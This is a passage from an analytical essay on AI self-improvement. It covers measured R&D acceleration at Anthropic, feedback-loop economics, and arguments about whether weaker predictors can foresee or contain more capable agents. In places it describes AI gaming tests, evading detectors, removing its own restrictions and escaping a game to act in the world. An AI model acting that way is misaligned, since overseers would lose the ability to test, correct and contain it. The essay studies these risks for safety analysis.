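| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years |
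| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times more efficient. With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so the formula must stop applying at some point, most likely because software would approach the best efficiency possible for its task.

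Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a range of about 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central guess of 1.2. Values in that range can lead to either an explosion or a long slowdown.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The model treats research as pure thinking, but researchers test most ideas by training AI models, which takes computing power. If a company had a thousand times as many automated researchers but no more chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments. The model also leaves out the work that copies would duplicate, the months that a large training run takes, and the people who still do part of the research.

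In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If a laboratory where research labour and computing power matter equally gets 100 times as much labour but no extra computing power, its research output rises about thirtyfold when the elasticity is 2 and tenfold when it is 1. When the elasticity is 0.5, output less than doubles, and it would stay below double however much labour the laboratory added.

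Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic version, labour could replace computing power quite easily. When they accounted for the growing size of leading models, which makes full-scale experiments need more computing power, labour could hardly replace computing power at all. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two versions.

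A better researcher wastes fewer experiments and learns more from small ones, and more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers may find this out only by training a large model. How much better researchers and software can speed up AI research probably depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, which nobody has settled.

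### What the laboratories count

The figure companies quote most often is the share of their merged code (code accepted into their shared software) that AI writes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share is a poor measure of how much research gets done. If engineers dictated to Claude the same programs they used to write by hand, the share would rise but research would go no faster.

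Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, several standard economic models all imply that a researcher's output more than doubles. In a simplified case, coding makes up a third of research, and doubling the amount of code alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3). Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since AI tends to make code so easy to write that people produce it even when nobody badly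 needs it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude automates. Claude "leads" a task if it does the work under human supervision, and the share of research it leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, points out that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's graph but completes none of them autonomously. Anthropic's own models rated the tasks, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the index.

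OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam notes that without human intervention, OpenAI's models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks a person could do in under 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete alone 80% of the time would also take a person about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than its average over the first seven months of the year. Someone can therefore describe the same system as doing days or minutes of work, depending on how much human help they allow.

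Staff surveys give the largest estimates but the weakest evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without getting tired. Redwood would expect much faster progress if that were true, but found it unclear what Anthropic meant.

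In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and added that people answer such questions unreliably. By October, in informal polls, staff estimated the gain from Anthropic's best internal model at about twelvefold.

Even if a reported twelvefold gain is accurate, the company may not be developing models twelve times faster. If AI makes 55% of the work in a project twelve times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole project goes about twice as fast. If AI did that 55% instantly, the project would still go only 2.2 times as fast.

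### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal records of training, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

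Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, where a computer or a language model can grade the result. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how steeply the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. A single strong release can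 look like a faster trend, but a one-time jump becomes less plausible if several later models continue the steeper line.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Such an index has no natural unit, so its builders must decide how much harder one task is than another. If the scale gives too many points for progress on hard tasks, recent models will seem to improve faster than they do. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well.

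When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of tasks also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that require a model to act on its own, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Todd thinks coding is more relevant to a feedback loop, so a narrower index might still be better to watch.

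METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the reasoning METR was able to publish, which is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but do not easily explain why it lasted. But one of the researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

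In the interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more. For experiments like these, the bottleneck was labour rather than computing power. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop further progress within twelve months. If that is right, the most pessimistic version of the computing-power argument does not apply yet. But METR has little confidence in its current view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it learned more.

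METR also lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. One, reported by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, is that the gains may be limited to tasks that are easy to grade and may not extend to "messy" ones. An entry in METR's *Notes* supports this concern with the finding that people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. A model's score on an index can therefore rise faster than its usefulness to a researcher.

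### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

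According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning line. METR also judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

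When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it still did not find a sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document published with that model gave a speedup of at least 1.5. A similar document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because METR also had data on newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

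| Estimate | Based on | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | The company's judgement of models up to mid-July | Below 2 |
| Private version of that report | The same judgement, with internal figures | Just below 2, though more than 2 was "plausible" |
| Document for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The company's assessment | At least 1.5 |
| Document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's index, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
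| METR, Anthropic's index | Models since October 2025, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with all developers' models | Benchmark scores | 1.4 |
| METR, overall | All the evidence it saw | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A claim that the acceleration is at least 1.5 is consistent with 1.9, and confirming a sustained doubling takes longer than measuring the slope of a trend line. The periods also differ, since METR could use models that finished training after Anthropic's August report. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to describe a number very close to 2, but that description determines whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

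Outsiders cannot check who is right. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to report that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the removals make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real if the speedup comes from better methods. But withholding the causes also means that the public has to trust METR about the information that would help most in forecasting what comes next.

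### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The pace of AI progress can double without starting an explosion. Suppose people and new chips produce one unit of progress, and the better AI that results produces another half unit. That half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on. The total approaches two units, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. If each unit instead produced at least one more, the total would grow without limit, and the loop could continue even if people stopped contributing.

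Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In this example, each unit of progress would now produce 0.1 to 0.2 of a further unit, so the loop would make progress only about 11% to 25% faster. He bases part of his case on the gap between benchmarks and real research. Benchmark trends suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time, sixteen times the 15 minutes that OpenAI measured on its own research in July. Naam grants that the tasks are different, and that people who forecast AI progress have often underestimated it.

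METR's central figures suggest a stronger loop. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, each unit of progress produces about 0.4 of a further unit. The same calculation gives about 0.2 at the low end of METR's range, which matches Naam, and between 0.5 and 0.6 at the high end. All of these are below 1, but the calculation assumes that the pace has settled, and a runaway process would also pass through a doubling on its way up. The difference would show in whether the pace levels off at about twice the old rate or keeps climbing, and a year of data, most of it withheld, is too little to tell.

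The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop will ever become strong enough. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that predictions of an explosion rest on strong assumptions about growth, which need much better evidence than anyone has offered. Good ideas become harder to find, and one slow step can hold up a whole process. Even rapid growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of a computer's speed adds a roughly similar amount to its playing strength.

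Ideas get harder to find, but this does not by itself keep r below 1. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same period, chip density doubled about twenty times, so r for chips was around 5. Progress in chips still did not accelerate explosively, because faster chips did not do the research on the next ones. Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer, because the model measures software efficiency, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency might make a machine only moderately better at research.

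Yudkowsky makes the opposite case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argues that the researchers who improved chips all thought at ordinary human speed, and that progress would have been much faster if they had run on their own chips. He also appeals to human evolution. Human brains are about three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors' abilities grew greatly with no sign that each gain took natural selection longer than the last. The evidence from chips is stronger, since much of the human advance may be due to culture. Yudkowsky does not claim to have measured the returns, and he mainly proposes that researchers write down explicit growth curves and test them against history.

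Concern has also grown among people closer to current systems. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a joint paper on the pace of AI. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. After METR's assessment appeared, thezvi went further, arguing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That estimate depends on a short trend continuing while AI's role changes several times, from helping researchers to replacing them.

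In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note on a new paper that models the loop, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham find that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining. This fits both METR's doubled pace and Naam's view that no explosion is under way, but not the idea that the loop will stay as weak as it is now.

The loop could also strengthen suddenly. If AI did 90% of research instantly and people did the rest at their present speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 99% it would go a hundred times as fast, so the last few tasks to be automated would matter more than all the earlier ones. But if the remaining 1% were waiting for training runs to finish, better AI could speed it up only by learning the same things from shorter runs.

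## Whether a less capable predictor can foresee a more capable agent

However fast AI research goes, people could prepare for the results if they knew how the new machines would behave. Vinge's principle is the best-known argument that they could not predict that behaviour in detail. For example, anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Arbital limits the principle to fields too complicated for perfect play, and to predictors who work without a machine's help. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, where anyone who knows the right strategy can force a draw even against a superintelligence.

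The principle is about predicting every move, which is much harder than predicting most of them. A strong club player can guess many of Deep Blue's moves, because some are forced and others are obvious. But if she guesses each move with 90% accuracy, her chance of getting a whole 40-move game right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and the moves she misses are likely to be the ones that beat her.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

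A chess fan can be very unsure of a strong player's next move but almost certain who will win. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game | Expected points from ten games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
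| 200 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

The formula uses no information about the moves. A player in the middle of a game often has about 30 legal moves, and a beginner watching two players rated 800 points apart may have no idea which move comes next but can still be almost certain of the result.

A spectator can't easily predict the moves of a chess player who knows more than they do, but can easily predict that the player will beat an opponent who knows much less. When Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the two were close in strength, so the result was also hard to predict. Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½. A machine's success is therefore predictable only on tasks that are well within its ability. If a self-improving machine set out to cure every cancer, we could know its goal exactly and still not know whether it would succeed.

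In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky explains the concept using an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from your probabilities. If you gave a move a 10% chance, RandomBlue plays it one time in ten. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to play far better.

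Someone who knows only the rules might give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. Those probabilities would not be overconfident, but a RandomBlue that chose its moves using them would play at random and lose to almost anyone. It would also play badly with a good player's probabilities. If they included a 2% chance on every turn of throwing away the queen, RandomBlue would do so at least once in about 55% of 40-move games.

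A surprising move also means something different from each player. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, you would suspect that it has found a checkmate you missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered. Your probabilities for Deep Blue's next move don't include your knowledge that it chooses moves because they help it win. With unlimited computing power, you would not need this separate knowledge, because you could work out where every sequence of moves leads.

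In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you expect to arrive, because your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well and knows the roads. A commenter replied that this isn't strange, since a thermostat is predictable in the same way. You can't predict when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but you can predict the temperature.

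The thermostat comparison is a good one, and it also shows when such predictions fail. The room will be cold if the heater is too weak for the weather, or if someone has changed the setting without telling you. We can predict a machine's results from its goal only if we know the goal, and a self-improving machine's goal is one of the things we want to predict. Arbital suggests that we might infer a goal by looking for a simple description of what an agent's past actions brought about. This works if the agent's goal stays the same, but it is difficult to predict whether it will.

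### Yampolskiy's proof

In 2019 Yampolskiy turned Vinge's principle into a short proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

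If step 1 means predicting every decision, the proof shows only that people will get at least one decision wrong. They might still predict most decisions, including the important ones. The paper's later title, listed in the references of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), is more careful and mentions only the impossibility of predicting "All Actions".

Step 2 assumes that the prediction arrives in time to use. One reader of Arbital objected that a person could find each of Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. This is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion for a move that took three minutes. A person who checked one position a minute without sleeping would need about 68,000 years to predict that move.

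Step 3 has a more serious problem. Suppose someone runs an exact copy of a chess program on a computer ten times as fast. She can learn each move before the original makes it, and could play it herself in time, but she would still not be as good at chess as the program, because she can't find the moves unaided. The proof therefore works only for unaided prediction, where the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence.

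If the predictor has a copy of the machine, prediction depends on access and computing power rather than intelligence. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the predictor would need the same random numbers as well as the same inputs. The predictor would also have to repeat all the machine's computation, so predicting a week of its work would take about 17 hours on a computer ten times as fast. A developer might manage this for a short task in a closed environment.

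*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* restates the proof in terms of models of the world. An agent needs a good model of its surroundings to act intelligently, so a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict that agent, a weaker one would have to reproduce the better model with its own worse one, which is supposed to be a contradiction. The essay considers the objection that the weaker agent might be faster or use a simpler model. Its answer is that intelligent agents are also under pressure to be fast and simple, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

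That is a fair reply about speed, but a weaker predictor does not need to reproduce the whole model. Suppose a weather service is right about rain on 95% of days and an amateur on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The amateur's forecast will match the service's on 77% of days, since both are right on 76% and both are wrong on 1%. His worse model makes him a less reliable predictor of the service, but still a useful one. This fits Yampolskiy's concession that statistical prediction remains possible.

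Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. This would follow only if safety required predicting every action. Engineers can design a railway signalling system that never gives two trains a green light for the same stretch of track at the same time, without knowing when any train will come. This kind of guarantee covers every action the system takes. Finding one for an advanced AI may be very hard, but the proof about predicting decisions does not rule it out.

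*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) gives a different kind of proof, based on what an observer can see. It measures an entity's intelligence by how long it survives. Suppose an observer can distinguish only ten states of an animal and ten of its surroundings, which makes 100 combinations. If the animal lives for more than 100 time steps, some combination must occur twice. If each combination always led to the same next one, the animal would repeat the cycle forever and never die. Since it does die, it must sometimes behave differently in situations that look identical to the observer, who therefore cannot predict it.

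The reasoning is valid but has little to do with intelligence in the usual sense. A candle that burns for a thousand steps and then goes out would also be unpredictable to someone who could see only whether it was lit. An observer who could see how much wax was left would predict this much better. The unpredictability depends on the observer, and better measurement can reduce it.

### Programs that no method can predict

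Computability theory limits every predictor, however intelligent, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend the point to AI agents that can run other programs. They describe an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if it finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do anything dangerous requires predicting whether the first program will finish, which no method can do for every program. They also show that any predictor that always gives an answer must be wrong about some agent, using the same argument that rules out a perfect evaluator.

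These results show that no single method can predict the behaviour of every possible agent. They don't rule out finding out whether a particular agent will do something dangerous on a particular input. The results also assume unlimited time or memory. Franco and Gershenson prove that if an agent has limited memory and each program it runs has a time limit, a predictor that can recognise a dangerous program can always get the answer by simulating the agent. This works because the agent must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it can only repeat itself.

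The simulation may take far too long. One of their examples is an agent that only adds 1 to a number, over and over. If the number has 64 bits, the agent goes through about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states before repeating one, which would take 585 years at a billion steps per second. They prove that a predictor that can only observe the agent's choices, without reading its code, must in the worst case check every state the agent will pass through.

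Reading the code helps with this example, since any programmer can see that counting is harmless. But Franco and Gershenson also construct an agent whose code is fully known but whose behaviour no method could predict quickly for every input and memory size, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. For real machines, then, computability theory supports the claim that in the worst cases we can't predict exact actions, especially whether the machine will ever do some particular thing. Nobody knows how often practical AI agents resemble these worst cases, and the theorems don't bear on how fast an agent will improve.

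### Processes without a shortcut

If someone turns over a coin every minute, you can tell which side will be up after 100 minutes without following every turn. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called processes with no such shortcut "computationally irreducible". To find the state of such a process after a million steps, you have to do about as much computation as the process does. Wolfram suggested that these processes are common in nature, and that this is why complex systems are so hard to understand.

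In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a system like this could still be predictable in outline. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells that change colour in steps. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives a result for each one, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random.

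Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, which threw away some of the detail. For 240 of the 256 rules, they found a new rule that predicts the blocks exactly. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. But if you use blocks of three cells and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the black areas shrink from their edges at a constant rate. You can predict this without working out what individual cells do.

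The result is weaker for processes that have been proved irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had such a proof, and rule 146 had none. The simplest description they found for rule 110 predicts only that the five-cell sequence white-black-white-black-white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. They admit that this is trivial. People worried about a dangerous machine would like to prove that certain things will never happen, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could not choose which sequence to rule out.

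*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* argues that almost every cellular automaton has a simpler description if its cells are grouped into large enough blocks. But a simple description may leave out everything anyone wants to know. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air as a whole remains predictable. The challenge, according to *Prediction*, is to find the right level of description.

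Physicists can describe air by its temperature and pressure. No comparable measures exist for a self-improving AI, though its overall test scores might serve. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine ended with similar scores, although nobody could have listed in advance the changes it would make.

Irreducibility therefore prevents us from predicting exact actions, particularly those far in the future. They remain predictable in principle, because a faster copy of the machine could compute them before the original acts. Shortcuts for predicting exact actions may also become rarer as a machine improves. If an outsider found a way to calculate its decisions with much less computation, the machine could adopt the same method and use the computing power it saved for something else.

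### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a different argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods. Someone who could state a future discovery in detail would already have made it. Popper also argued that neither a scientist nor a calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results.

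Each major redesign of a self-improving machine may depend on a new discovery. To describe exactly how the tenth version will work, we would have to invent its design ourselves. The first version can't know that design either until it has worked it out. I. J. Good had a similar thought when he declined to guess what principles later machines would devise.

Popper's argument resembles Vinge's principle and has a similar gap. It implies that no person, civilisation or machine can predict its own discoveries, even in principle. But an outsider who already had the knowledge could predict them, just as a mathematics teacher often knows what her pupils will find out next week. There may be no such outsider for discoveries that nobody has made.

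The argument also concerns only what people will discover, so it leaves room for forecasts of how quickly they will discover it. For decades, engineers correctly expected the density of computer chips to keep doubling about every two years, without knowing which inventions would make this possible. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions. His argument therefore applies to the designs of later machines and to any actions or outcomes that depend on those designs.

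### What tests of one version show about the next

These arguments also apply to machines that don't change themselves. A chess program that never changes is still unpredictable to a weaker player. Self-modification adds a separate problem, because people learn how a system behaves by testing it, and tests of one version are evidence about the next only if something relevant stays the same.

Past behaviour may not be enough to predict what a system will do, even when the system does not change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease and has learned exactly how well each one works. Observers want to know which it would choose for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper gives two different models of the disease that the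 AI might have learned. The table shows the share of patients who do well under each model.

| | Patients seen so far (both models) | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observers have seen. In the original group, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and both models give the same predictions for them. The predictions differ for the other 60%, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at that blood pressure. An AI that had learned model 1 would choose treatment B for the new patients, and one that had learned model 2 would choose A. Observers could not tell which model an AI had learned by watching it treat more of the original patients.

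Bellot and colleagues worked out when observers can rule out an action by an AI in a new environment, assuming the AI's beliefs about the tested environment are accurate and it chooses what it thinks best. Observers can predict its actions better if the new conditions were common in the tests, or if they tested the AI in several environments. But if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, observers cannot rule out any action.

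Their theorems are about an unchanged AI in a changed environment. A system that modifies itself could change its model of the world, its goals and how it makes decisions. If we know nothing about the modification, we should be able to predict no more from its old behaviour than in their worst case. Usually we would know something, though. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the language model's weights stayed frozen, so tests of the model's knowledge remained relevant after every change to the scaffold.

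Safety test results can quickly lose their value as a system redesigns itself. If a system passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time in similar cases. But suppose each redesign has an independent 5% chance of removing whatever made the system safe. After 20 redesigns, the chance that it is still there is 36%. If the risk is 1% per redesign, the chance is 82%. We cannot estimate this risk from the original tests, because they involved only one version.

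The obvious remedy is to test every new version, which works if the tests are good and testers have enough time. If testing takes two weeks and a new version appears every week, the results will always be for a version that has already been replaced. Testers could insist on holding each version until its results are in, but this would slow down improvement, so a company racing its competitors might be reluctant to agree.

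Repeated tests can also become less informative. If a self-improving system keeps only the changes that raise its test score, later versions will be good at passing the tests, whether or not they have the quality the tests are meant to measure. A system that understands how people predict it could also change its behaviour deliberately. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the people and machines around an AI may adapt once they expect it to predict them.

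*Solipsistic Superintelligence* adds that nobody can observe in advance what a capable system will do at large scale among others who know about it, because that situation has never existed. Past data is still useful, but it cannot show whether the new situation differs in some important way. These problems make behaviour hard, and sometimes impossible, for us to predict. It is still predictable in principle, because a predictor with the new version's code and enough computing power would not have to rely on old tests.

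Knowing what a system cannot change gives a firmer basis for prediction. If its only connection to the outside world is a text screen, and it cannot change this, testers can rule out many actions for all later versions. If it can change only its scaffold, they know that its weights will stay the same. But if the system can remove a restriction from its own code, a later version might not have it, so that restriction is no better a basis for prediction than any other behaviour.

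### Options that nobody imagined

Restrictions help most when people have thought of every way around them. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a beginner on the board, because she cannot imagine everything it might do. She can easily contain it in the wider world, because she knows it won't knock the board over.

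A more capable machine might be able to act outside the game. A person who knows the basic strategy can hold a perfect player of noughts and crosses to a draw. But Yudkowsky imagines such a player using its own transistors as a radio, getting onto the internet and paying a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that any simple game takes place inside a much more complicated world. Knowing the rules is enough only if the machine has no way to act outside the game.

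In the stronger form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts we don't know, so we would not recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to bring in cold water from a river, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

A machine less capable than people can still be uncontainable, because it can surprise them by searching among options they tend to ignore. The agent that raised its score by removing the markers a detector looked for is an example. A surprising action is therefore weak evidence that a machine is generally cleverer than its designers.

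Unknown options undermine predictions of side effects more than predictions of success. If an agent chooses well, an extra option can only help it reach its goal, so we can be confident that it will succeed without knowing which method it will use. But each method has its own side effects. If engineers know nine ways to make a chemical and all of them leave the river clean, they may expect the river to stay clean. A machine that finds a cheaper tenth way could poison the river while still producing the chemical. Side effects may therefore become harder to predict as the machine becomes more capable, even as its success becomes easier to predict.

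Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that most of the infinitely many paths to any good result are unsafe. Even if that is true, we can't infer from it how often a machine would take an unsafe path, because machines don't choose paths at random. Most of the possible routes to an airport go through people's gardens, but drivers use the roads. Whether a machine avoids a harm depends on whether its goal or its restrictions give it a reason to. Designers may not have supplied such a reason for side effects that nobody has thought of.

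Some predictions hold even when we cannot list a machine's options. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry, because we understand the physics of atoms well enough to rule it out. We understand human psychology much less well, and people have often found surprising ways to influence one another, so it would be unwise to assume that we know every way a machine might persuade someone.

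*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that Vingean uncertainty makes it hard to describe exactly how a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with ours, would cause a disaster. If so, the lack of a detailed story is not good evidence that such an AI would be safe, nor is it evidence of danger, since a harmless AI could also act in ways we cannot foresee. To judge the danger, we would need to know something about the AI's goals, or at least which means it would seek whatever its goals were.

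## Whether self-improvement would push behaviour towards a common pattern

People may be able to predict how a machine will pursue its goal without knowing what the goal is. Omohundro argued for this in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He expected self-improvement to remove inconsistencies of the kind found in people and animals, so that very different machines would end up making decisions in the same way, though he granted that a self-improving machine sounds extremely unpredictable. If he is right, a machine with fewer inherited limits than a human would be easier to predict in some respects.

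### Preferences that waste resources

In Omohundro's example, someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Wherever she is, she would rather be in another city, so she keeps driving. If each drive costs $10, every loop leaves her where she started and $30 poorer.

Inconsistent beliefs about chance can be just as expensive. Suppose a man thinks each of the two horses in a race has a 60% chance of winning. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells him both collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whichever horse wins.

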